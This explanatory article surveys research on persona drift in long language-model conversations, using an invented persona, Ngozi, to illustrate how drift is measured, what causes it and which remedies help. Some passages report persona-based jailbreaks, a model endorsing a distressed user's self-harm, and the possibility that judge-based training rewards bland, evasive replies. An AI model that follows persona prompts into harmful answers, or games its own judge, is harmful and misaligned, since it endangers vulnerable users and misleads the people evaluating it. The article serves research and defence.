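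Fraile Navarro worked out this way of sorting the answers after the human and model coders had disagreed. Under the original rules, the result was 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

In another test, the greeting didn't mention Paul's name. None of the ten agents without the prompt said anything odd about who Paul was, but all ten identified as Claude when asked directly. The change of identity therefore didn't depend on the name in the earlier greetings, which had only made it visible.

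Fraile Navarro describes this as a difference between represented and enacted identity. A persona is represented if the context contains information about it, and enacted if the agent says "I" as that character. After the prompt disappeared, the conversation history still represented Paul, but the agent no longer spoke as him.

This is narrower than the difference between a stated and an enacted persona, because the evidence for enactment here is an answer to a direct question. In the ADHD study, self-reports held steady while behaviour faded. Paul's agents showed the reverse pattern, behaving normally in conversation but revealing the change when asked directly, so self-reports and observed behaviour cannot replace each other as evidence.

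If Ngozi's app had the same fault, she would probably still remember that the operation is on Thursday, because that message is in the history, but her style, values and background could all disappear at once. Fraile Navarro didn't test recall or score these properties, so this is only a prediction. A tester can check for the fault by asking "Who am I talking to?" in a copy of the conversation, preferably after the session has been idle and resumed. "I'm an AI assistant. Ngozi is the name of this bot" would fail. "Ngozi. An AI, if you must know" would pass even though it admits to being an AI, because every agent that kept the prompt also mentioned the underlying model.

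The study covers one model and one software setup. The heartbeats came in quick succession, so the study can't show what happens over days. The conversation that maintained the persona differed from a heartbeat because it came from a person and was about Paul's character, and either difference could explain why it worked.

### Do the scores group by property or by method?

A single judge's bias can lower all four scores together, so four separate scores don't prove that a tester has measured four separate things. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod test to detect this problem. The tester measures each property in at least two ways. If the tests work, two measures of the same property should agree more closely than measures of two different properties, even when those two measures use the same method.

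A tester could measure both Ngozi's style and her values in two ways. A questionnaire asks her to describe how she talks and what she prioritizes, and a judge model scores her ordinary replies. Suppose the tester runs 100 conversations with one model and records how much each score changes between turns 5 and 40. The table gives invented correlations between these changes for three possible outcomes.

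| Pair of scores | Grouped by property | Grouped by method | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style by questionnaire, style by judge | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Values by questionnaire, values by judge | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Style by questionnaire, values by questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Style by judge, values by judge | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Style by questionnaire, values by judge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
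| Style by judge, values by questionnaire | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

If the scores group by property, the tester has good evidence that style and values are distinct and that the tests can separate them. If they group by method, the results depend more on how the tester measured Ngozi than on what changed in her. In the last column, even scores that share neither a property nor a method rise and fall together. A biased judge couldn't cause that, because the questionnaire doesn't use the judge. This pattern would suggest that style and values weaken for the same reason.

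The disagreement between ANCHOR's questionnaire and its turn-level judgements might be a case of grouping by method, but only the correlations could confirm this, because two measures can give very different scores and still be closely correlated. In the memory benchmark by Jia and colleagues, for instance, the scores for direct questions and situations differed by 41 points, but the model might still have handled the same memories best in both.

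#### The test in practice

Zhang and colleagues, who compared personas' self-reports with their behaviour, ran the multitrait-multimethod test on their questionnaire, scenario choices and free answers, which cover six personality traits. For the 75 well-known people and characters, they ran 360 tests, each of which had three requirements:

| Requirement | Share of tests that met it |
|---|---|
| Two measures of the same trait are positively correlated. | 99% |
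| That correlation is higher than those between different traits measured in different ways. | 79% |
| It is also higher than those between different traits measured in the same way. | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The share that met all three requirements was 75% for personas built from conversations in WildChat and 63% for personas from LMSYS, another collection of real chats. Results differed a lot between traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time. With the well-known personas, creative imagination met the second requirement in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. The same tests can therefore separate some traits but not others, so a tester needs to check each of Ngozi's four properties rather than rely on an overall pass rate.

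The researchers also compared each persona's scenario choices with all 75 self-reports to find the closest match. The closest match was the persona's own self-report about 15% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. The self-reports clearly carried some information about individual personas, but another persona's self-report was usually a closer match.

This is good evidence that language-model personas can have distinguishable traits, but it isn't evidence about drift, because Zhang and colleagues didn't follow the personas through long conversations. They also point out that their data don't cover cultural differences in how people express traits. All three measures came from the same model, so its general way of answering could have raised the correlations.

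#### Two ways to misread the correlations

A tester running this test on drift should calculate the correlations separately for each model. If the data mix strong and weak models, the strong ones may do better on all four properties, which would make the properties look correlated even if they are unrelated within each model.

Noise has the opposite effect. If a test gives different results when the tester repeats it on the same conversation, its correlation with any other test will be too low. The standard formula is

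observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that isn't noise. Suppose the style test has a reliability of 0.81 and the test of cultural framing has one of 0.49. Even if the two properties always faded together, the observed correlation would be only 0.63. A tester might take this as a sign that they are partly separate, when it only shows that the cultural test is unreliable. Repeating each test in several copies of the same conversation gives an estimate of its reliability.

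### The case for a single cause

All four properties come from the same short system prompt. If the prompt's effect on the replies fades, Ngozi's voice, priorities, background and memories should all weaken together. The same should happen if the model moves back towards its default character, perhaps along the axis that Lu and colleagues found in models' activations. In either case, the four tests would measure the same decline, and one good test would be enough.

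The best evidence that different parts of a persona fail together comes from *Persistent Personas?*, where average scores for background knowledge, style and staying in character all fell. But one judge model gave all three scores, so some of the agreement may come from the scoring. The averages could also fall together if the losses happened in different dialogues, with style failing in half of them and knowledge in the other half.

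Model A's uneven scores might seem to rule out a single cause, but they don't. We can write the loss of a property in one conversation as

loss = λ · g + u

where g is how far the persona as a whole has faded, λ is how sensitive this property is to that fading, and u is anything that affects only this property. Suppose that g is 0.5 and that nothing else is going on, so u is 0 throughout.

| | Style | Values | Cultural framing | Memory |
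|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (λ) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss (λ × 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Retention | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

These are exactly model A's scores, and they come from one cause. The differences in sensitivity are also plausible. The model can easily remember that Ngozi has two sons because that is in the prompt, but to describe her Christmas memories it has to fill in many details that the prompt leaves out.

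A single cause can't explain a reversal, though. Suppose the same model, in a different kind of conversation, produced model C's scores. With the same sensitivities, the loss of 0.60 in style would require g to be 3, while the loss of 0.05 in values would require it to be about 0.06. No single g fits both, so something else must have affected style.

Psychologists call this kind of reversal a double dissociation. To look for one, a tester could simulate two users. The first would write to Ngozi in long, polite, hedged paragraphs, which might pull her style away from short sentences. The second would write plainly but argue for ambition at every turn. If only her style weakens with the first user and only her values weaken with the second, the two properties can fail separately. Only one of these results would be much weaker evidence, because the property that changed may be more sensitive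 than the other.

On the single-cause view, style and values should instead weaken in the same conversations, at around the same turns, whichever of them the user puts under pressure. A tester who knew how much Ngozi's style had weakened could then predict most of the weakening in her values. There may also be both a general fading that affects every property and pressures that affect one property at a time. In that case, separate tests would still be worth running, but their results would overlap.

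*BRIDGE*, a method for keeping personas consistent over long conversations, is based on the idea that a character's words, intentions and memories can become inconsistent with each other. Its example is a forgetful detective who suddenly recalls a vivid childhood memory. The example doesn't show how often such inconsistencies occur, but it illustrates one that separate scores can miss. The memory might fit the detective's biography and the voice might be right, but a forgetful man shouldn't remember his childhood so clearly. A judge that scores the properties one at a time should therefore also check whether they fit together.

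### Which properties have come apart

The four properties form six pairs. For most of them, there is little or no evidence that one can fail while the other holds.

| Pair | Signs that they can separate | Signs that they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Style and values | Ji and colleagues' models matched a role's register better than its outlook. | Agents with a persuasive style were less faithful to their values. |
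| Style and memory | MemRole equalled Claude in its use of memory but was less faithful to the character. | Style and background knowledge both fell in *Persistent Personas?* |
| Values and memory | No direct test | Changing agents' memories also changed their behaviour. |
| Values and cultural framing | No direct test | Once a prompt described a persona's values, adding a nationality made little difference to survey answers. |
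| Style and cultural framing | No direct test | No direct test |
| Memory and cultural framing | No direct test | No direct test |

The evidence that style and values can separate comes from conversations of three to five turns, so it doesn't show whether one can drift without the other over a longer conversation.

The MemRole experiments come closest to showing a double dissociation between style and memory. Removing one reasoning step mainly lowered the memory score, and removing another mainly lowered the dialogue score, although the dialogue score covers much more than style.

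The clearest separations are within single properties. In the ReverieMem experiments, one change to the memory system improved recall but made characters worse at declining questions, and another did the reverse. There is therefore stronger evidence for separating recall from respecting the limits of a character's knowledge than for separating, say, values from cultural framing. The distinction between what a persona says about itself and how it behaves is also better supported than most of the pairs in the table.

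Cultural framing has the weakest evidence of the four. ANCHOR's definition of persona collapse doesn't mention it, so even that audit doesn't show whether Ngozi's cultural framing can drift while the other three stay consistent.

The four personas from the cultural framing test, two versions of Ngozi and two of Margaret, could help to settle whether framing and values can fail separately. One user would spend 30 turns on English Christmases and never mention family duty or careers. Another would talk about life in Enugu while arguing that ambition should come first. If Ngozi loses only her framing with the first user and only her values with the second, the two can fail separately. If talk of English Christmases is enough to make her advice to the nurse more neutral, the model may be treating her background and priorities as parts of the same thing.

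## Finding the cause of drift and choosing a remedy

The four tests may show that by turn 40 Ngozi's advice has become neutral while her sentences have stayed short, but they don't show why. The reason matters because different causes need different remedies. Repeating the persona prompt may not help much if the model is copying the user, and retraining the model is an expensive fix if the software has stopped sending the prompt.

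A software fault is the easiest cause to rule out. The tester reads the exact text the model received at turn 40 and checks that it includes the persona prompt. This check would have exposed the fault in Paul's agent at once. If the prompt is there, the tester then looks for the reason it has so little effect.

### Less attention for the system prompt

When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the result. Researchers call these weights attention. The usual formula is

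aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the model's score for the relevance of token i. The weights add up to 1, so the system prompt has to share a fixed total with everything said since. Suppose that Ngozi's prompt has 130 tokens and that the model scores every token as equally relevant. After 870 tokens of conversation, the prompt gets 13% of the attention. After 12,870 tokens, it gets 1%. Real models can give an important prompt far more weight than this, but it still competes with more text at every turn.

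Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed this "attention decay" as a cause of drift. They had copies of LLaMA 2 70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. According to Leins and colleagues, Li's correction, split-softmax, guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention however long the conversation gets. If the prompt's share had fallen to 5% and the correction raised it to 20%, every attention weight on the prompt would quadruple and every other weight would shrink to 84% of its previous value, so the user's latest message would count for a little less. The correction also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which most commercial services don't offer.

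Attention decay probably doesn't fully explain drift. In *Persistent Personas?*, models drifted out of character faster in everyday tasks than in interviews with the same number of tokens, so the content of the conversation must matter as well as its length.

### The pull of the default assistant

The Assistant Axis is a way to measure how content moves a model. Lu and colleagues build it from the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) that they recorded for their 275 roles. The model answers 240 questions in each role and again as itself, and a judge model picks out the replies that fully take on the role. The researchers then subtract the average activations for those roles from the average for the default assistant.

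The result is a direction, v, that points from other characters towards the Assistant. Projecting a reply's activations h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩, shows how close the model is to its default Assistant persona in that reply.

Pushing the activations along this direction changes the model's behaviour, so the direction influences behaviour as well as describing it. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

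The axis also helps explain why these models drifted in talk about therapy and philosophy but not much in coding. Across 100 conversations on each of four subjects, a user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). It was a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

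Practical requests can also pull an assigned persona back to the default. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider tips. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the Assistant, and questions such as how a hobby trader should do research moved it closer. After enough of these, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. This is only one conversation, but it fits the faster fading during tasks in *Persistent Personas?*

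The model might therefore stop playing Ngozi and answer as an assistant when a user asks about a tax form, even if it would still play her well on another subject. To check, a tester can copy the conversation at turn 40 and replace only the last message with a question about her sons. If the model plays Ngozi again, the request is a more likely cause than the length of the conversation.

Ordinary training on human preferences may strengthen this pull. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that it often makes models cheerful and helpful, which conflicts with playing someone who is depressed or disagreeable. It could also weaken Ngozi's dry put-downs.

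### Copying what is already in the conversation

A model also takes its cue from the replies it has just read, both its partner's and its own.

Two models talking to each other can settle into an attractor state, a set of habits that recurs whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping recount the best-known case, which Anthropic described in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to thanking each other and ended up exchanging symbols.

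In their own debates, Ko and Geiping found a milder version in every model. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies on different topics were closer to one another than to those of the most similar other model. The final replies were also similar when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds or removed the instructions to support or oppose a view.

To measure how far a partner pulls a model from its usual endpoint, they calculate

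α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

where s_A and s_B are the embeddings of the two models' final replies when each debates itself, and m is the embedding of model A's final reply when it debates B. A value of 0 means that A shows no movement towards B's endpoint, and 1 means that it has moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.266. The models also moved in directions that α doesn't capture, so a final reply wasn't simply a blend of two styles.

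Assigned opinions also weakened. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended towards neutral views whichever side of a debate they had to defend, while Grok held its position. The models had no persona beyond that side, so these results are only indirect evidence about Ngozi's values.

*SPASM* offers more direct evidence that the partner affects a persona. It generated ten conversations for each of 500 personas. For each conversation, it used the persona's messages to find the most similar other conversation, then checked whether both had the same persona. When GPT-4o mini played the personas, they matched 96% of the time with another copy of GPT-4o mini as partner, 82% with Qwen-Plus and 50% with DeepSeek V3.2. Each persona had its own reason for seeking help, so the measure reflects both what the personas talked about and how they talked.

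A model's earlier mistakes can also lead to later ones, as may have happened with the characters in *Persistent Personas?*. *OSPD* describes this as a form of "exposure bias". A model usually trains on text that people or other models wrote, but in a conversation it continues from its own replies. The paper's results fit this explanation, because the method's performance fell most when its training dialogues no longer came from the model itself.

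A tester can tell the two kinds of copying apart by editing two versions of the conversation. In the first, the tester rewrites the user's long, polite messages in a plain style. In the second, the tester keeps the user's messages and rewrites Ngozi's weaker replies in her usual voice. If only the second edit restores her voice at turn 40, the model was probably copying its own weaker replies.

### Reminders and repeated prompts

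Sending the persona description again is the simplest remedy. Leins and colleagues compared several versions of this remedy in conversations with simulated students who have ADHD. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, and ran 200 conversations for each remedy.

The short reminder told the model to remember its persona and let it show naturally, while another version repeated the complete persona prompt. Both were added either at three fixed points or whenever the observers' score had moved too far from its first value. A monitoring model wrote a more specific instruction by comparing the student's recent behaviour with its first ratings, item by item, and describing what to correct in two to four sentences. Each intervention stayed in the context for only one reply.

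The scores below run from 0 to 54, and higher scores mean more visible symptoms. The last column shows how much each remedy reduced the rate of decline from the second measurement onwards.

| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
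| Full prompt, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full prompt, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% figure excludes the steep early drop. Over the whole conversation, students with specific instructions lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 points the control group lost. The control group lost roughly 8 of those points between the first two measurements, before any remedy could take effect. Starting the remedy earlier would make sense, but the study didn't test that.

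Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also led to more interventions, with a median of four repeated prompts or five short reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full prompt worked somewhat better than the short reminder across all the data, but the difference wasn't significant for strong or moderate symptoms alone.

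The specific instruction was clearly the most effective, but its advantage may be partly artificial. The monitor used the same questionnaire that determined the final score, so its instructions may have led the students to show the symptoms on the list. Its target was the student's first ratings, so if the model had played the persona badly from the start, the monitor would have preserved that. This remedy also takes the most work to run, because four judges have to rate the conversation regularly and another model has to write the instructions, whereas repeating a fixed prompt only adds some text.

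For Ngozi, a specific instruction might be "You have been leaving every decision to the user. In your next reply, take a side." The tester should then score her values on a dilemma the monitor hasn't seen. An instruction to put the nurse's father first would practically dictate Ngozi's answer to the nurse.

The control group received no message, so some of the benefit could come from any interruption. Ding and colleagues' coding study found that long sessions changed the default assistant's manner, and that a placebo repaired the output format as well as a short reminder did. The differences between the remedies in Leins and colleagues' study suggest that content also matters, but a test of reminders for Ngozi should include an unrelated message of the same length.

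### Refreshing the persona's memory

A developer can also replace old conversation with an updated description of the persona. In *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), every ten turns a separate memory writer updates a summary of the persona's identity, speaking style, values, boundaries and recent commitments. The model then receives this summary and the latest messages instead of the full history.

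They used the eight fictional characters from *Persistent Personas?* to compare this with a fixed prompt and the full history in 100-turn dialogues. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| | With refresh | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | 4.72 | 3.88 |
| Style | 4.38 | 3.47 |
| Knowledge of the character | 4.33 | 3.48 |
| Average | 4.48 | 3.61 |

The refresh both updated the description and removed old text. The improvement might come mostly from the shorter context, in which case a fixed prompt with only the latest messages would do nearly as well. Lin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

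In another test, seven agents with assigned personalities played the party game Werewolf, in which players accuse and try to mislead one another. After 100 turns, three of the four models were closer to their assigned Big Five scores with the refresh than without it. The refresh most helped GPT-4o mini, whose average deviation was 0.008 with it and 0.036 without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with the refresh (0.015, against 0.013 without it).

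A refresh could also make drift permanent. If Ngozi has given neutral advice for ten turns, the writer might record that she likes people to make up their own minds, and later replies would follow the new description. To reduce this risk, the software can copy the fixed claims on her list word for word at every refresh and let the writer change only those marked "may change". The summary or a searchable store also needs to include details such as Thursday's operation, because the old messages are no longer in the context.

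### Showing each speaker whose words are whose

When two models talk, the way the software labels the history can make them swap roles. Chat models normally receive a conversation as messages labeled "user" and "assistant", and write the assistant's replies. So if the model playing Ngozi's user receives a history in which Ngozi's messages are labeled "assistant", it may start to speak as Ngozi.

SPASM stores each message with the name of its speaker. Before a model replies, it relabels the history so that the model's own messages are labeled "self" and the other speaker's are labeled "partner". The words and their order stay the same.

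The researchers compared relabelling with the usual way of joining messages, using nine pairings of three models. Human annotators found that a speaker had taken on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual method, depending on the pairing, and in none with relabelling. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, which is another reason to have people check a judge's results.

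The effect on drift was much smaller. In conversations of up to 20 messages, relabelling brought GPT-4o mini's later answers about its persona closer to its baseline answers, reducing the embedding distance by 0.024 to 0.042. DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable improvement. These questions measure how the models describe their personas, so they don't show whether behaviour became more stable.

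Relabelling needs no training and no extra replies, so it is worth doing whenever a model simulates Ngozi's user. It will probably help less in an ordinary app, where a person writes the user's messages and the model already has the assistant's role.

### Training a model to keep its persona

Developers who can change a model's weights have two further options. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own behaviour. Abdulhai and colleagues have the model play the persona in a conversation with a fixed partner. A judge model scores each reply on one of their three consistency measures, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely.

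Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These are relative increases, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 would count as 50%. If training started from the Llama 8B scores reported earlier, the new scores would be about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The paper's summary reports a drop of over 55% in inconsistency, which is a different quantity. In the example above, inconsistency would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, or by 75%.

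The gains may overstate how much the personas improved, because the same kind of judge score can serve as both the reward and the final test. A model could also learn to avoid saying anything specific, since a bland line doesn't contradict the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues tested new conversations but reused existing personas, so the gains don't show how the model would do with an unfamiliar character.

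OSPD instead uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The "teacher" copy gets a full character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the "student" eventually gets only a summary of about 100. The student generates replies, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own dialogues, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

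The difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It depends on which set comes first, and OSPD uses both orders. With S for the student and T for the teacher, the loss at token k is

(1 − αₖ) · D(S‖T) + αₖ · D(T‖S)

Here αₖ is close to 0 when the teacher's prediction is confident and close to 1 when it is uncertain. If a user asks Ngozi when she trained, the teacher gives almost all its probability to "1984", and the D(S‖T) term penalises the student for giving other years much probability. A greeting could use many different words, so the D(T‖S) term penalises the student for giving too little probability to any that are likely under the teacher.

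The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B in several ways and compared prompt-to-line consistency at different dialogue lengths. They used their own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning method. The training times are for eight H100 processors.

| Training method | Score at 10 turns | Score at 60 turns | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on example dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 | 4.2 hours |
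| Reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 38.5 hours |
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 | 18.6 hours |

OSPD also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on separate tests of character knowledge (67.3% against 57.2%) and style (67.9% against 61.5%). Hiding the character's history from the student during training mattered most in long dialogues. At 60 turns, 8% of dialogues contained invented details that contradicted earlier statements, compared with 23% without this step. The main comparisons come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

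All of these results are for models given only the short summary. On CharacterBench, a role-playing test scored from 1 to 5, OSPD scored 3.51 with the summary, while the original model scored 3.81 with the full profile and no additional training. With the full profile, reinforcement learning (4.35) and ordinary fine-tuning (4.23) both beat OSPD (4.08). A developer who has a detailed description of Ngozi should therefore try putting it in the prompt before training the model. The paper doesn't report whether the full profile also works better after 60 turns.

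### When the remedy works against the persona

Lu and colleagues' own remedy keeps a model close to its default assistant. They call it activation capping, although for this purpose it works as a minimum. At selected layers, the software changes the activations h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose that τ is 5. If a reply's projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the projection up to 5.

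The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections across their role-played and default replies, close to the default assistant's average. They applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to try to get harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

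They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a simulated user in distress talked about leaving the world behind, and Llama's original reply endorsed the idea. With capping, the reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

Because Ngozi usually drifts towards the default assistant, capping could make the default assistant more consistent and Ngozi less so. Capping still allows some role-play, since the capped Qwen accepted the role of information broker while refusing the harmful requests or suggesting legal alternatives. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure how capping affects the style, values, background or memory of a harmless character.

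Pushing a model away from the Assistant has risks too. A small push made models take on roles more fully, but a strong push often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. It also slightly increased the success of harmful persona prompts. This fits the finding in *Persistent Personas?* that models refused more unsafe requests as their characters faded. A developer who makes Ngozi more persistent should check that her "gives way" claims still give way, especially the one about sending a user with heavy bleeding for medical help.

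### Which remedy to try first

The studies rarely measured the four properties separately, so a remedy that helped with one may do nothing for the others.

| Remedy | Style | Values | Cultural framing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, repeated prompts and specific instructions | No | No, only ADHD symptoms | No | No |
| Memory refresh | Yes | No | No | Knowledge of the character |
| Relabelled history | No | Stated concerns and motivation only | No | No |
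| Reinforcement learning | Only within an overall score | Only within an overall score | Only within an overall score | Only within an overall score |
| Self-distillation | Yes | Only within broader scores | No | Character knowledge and history |
| Activation capping | No | No | No | No |

None of them has a separate result for cultural framing or shows whether a persona's advice kept its priorities. After applying any remedy to Ngozi, the tester should repeat all four tests with the same user messages and look for exaggeration as well as fading. A model that receives her description every few turns might start mentioning Enugu in every reply.

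The table below lists problems a tester might see and suggests the reasonable remedy that takes the least work for each. The pairings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. Several are untested, so the tester should confirm the cause in a copy of the conversation before applying a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ngozi suddenly says that she is an AI assistant and that Ngozi is the bot's name. | The software has dropped the persona prompt. | Send the prompt with every request, including after a pause. |
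| Her style and advice weaken gradually on every subject. | The prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. | Repeat the full prompt at fixed intervals, starting within the first few turns. |
| She is herself when talking about her sons but sounds like an assistant when helping with a tax form. | Practical requests pull the model towards its default. | Add an instruction on how she handles practical requests. |
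| She says that family comes first but gives neutral advice. | The model can repeat the description without acting on it. | Give a specific instruction before the next reply, then test a new dilemma. |
| One reply is out of character and the later ones follow it. | The model is building on its own slip. | Remove or regenerate that reply, or refresh the memory from the original fixed claims. |
| In a simulation, she starts speaking as the user. | The model has confused the two roles. | Relabel the history from each speaker's point of view. |
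| She picks up the user's long, polite sentences. | The model is imitating its partner. | Repeat her style instructions with a short example. |
| Her childhood memories become English or change from one reply to the next. | The prompt leaves too many details open. | Add specific memories, checked by people from Enugu. |
| She forgets that the operation is on Thursday. | The app failed to store or find the message, or the model overlooked it. | Put the message back into the context, then repair the step that failed. |
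| She still fades after all of this, and the developer controls the model's weights. | The model hasn't learned to keep a persona in long conversations. | Try self-distillation or reinforcement learning, and test on personas not used in training. |
| A model with no assigned persona encourages a distressed user's harmful ideas. | The model has moved away from its default assistant. | Use activation capping if the model's internals are accessible. |
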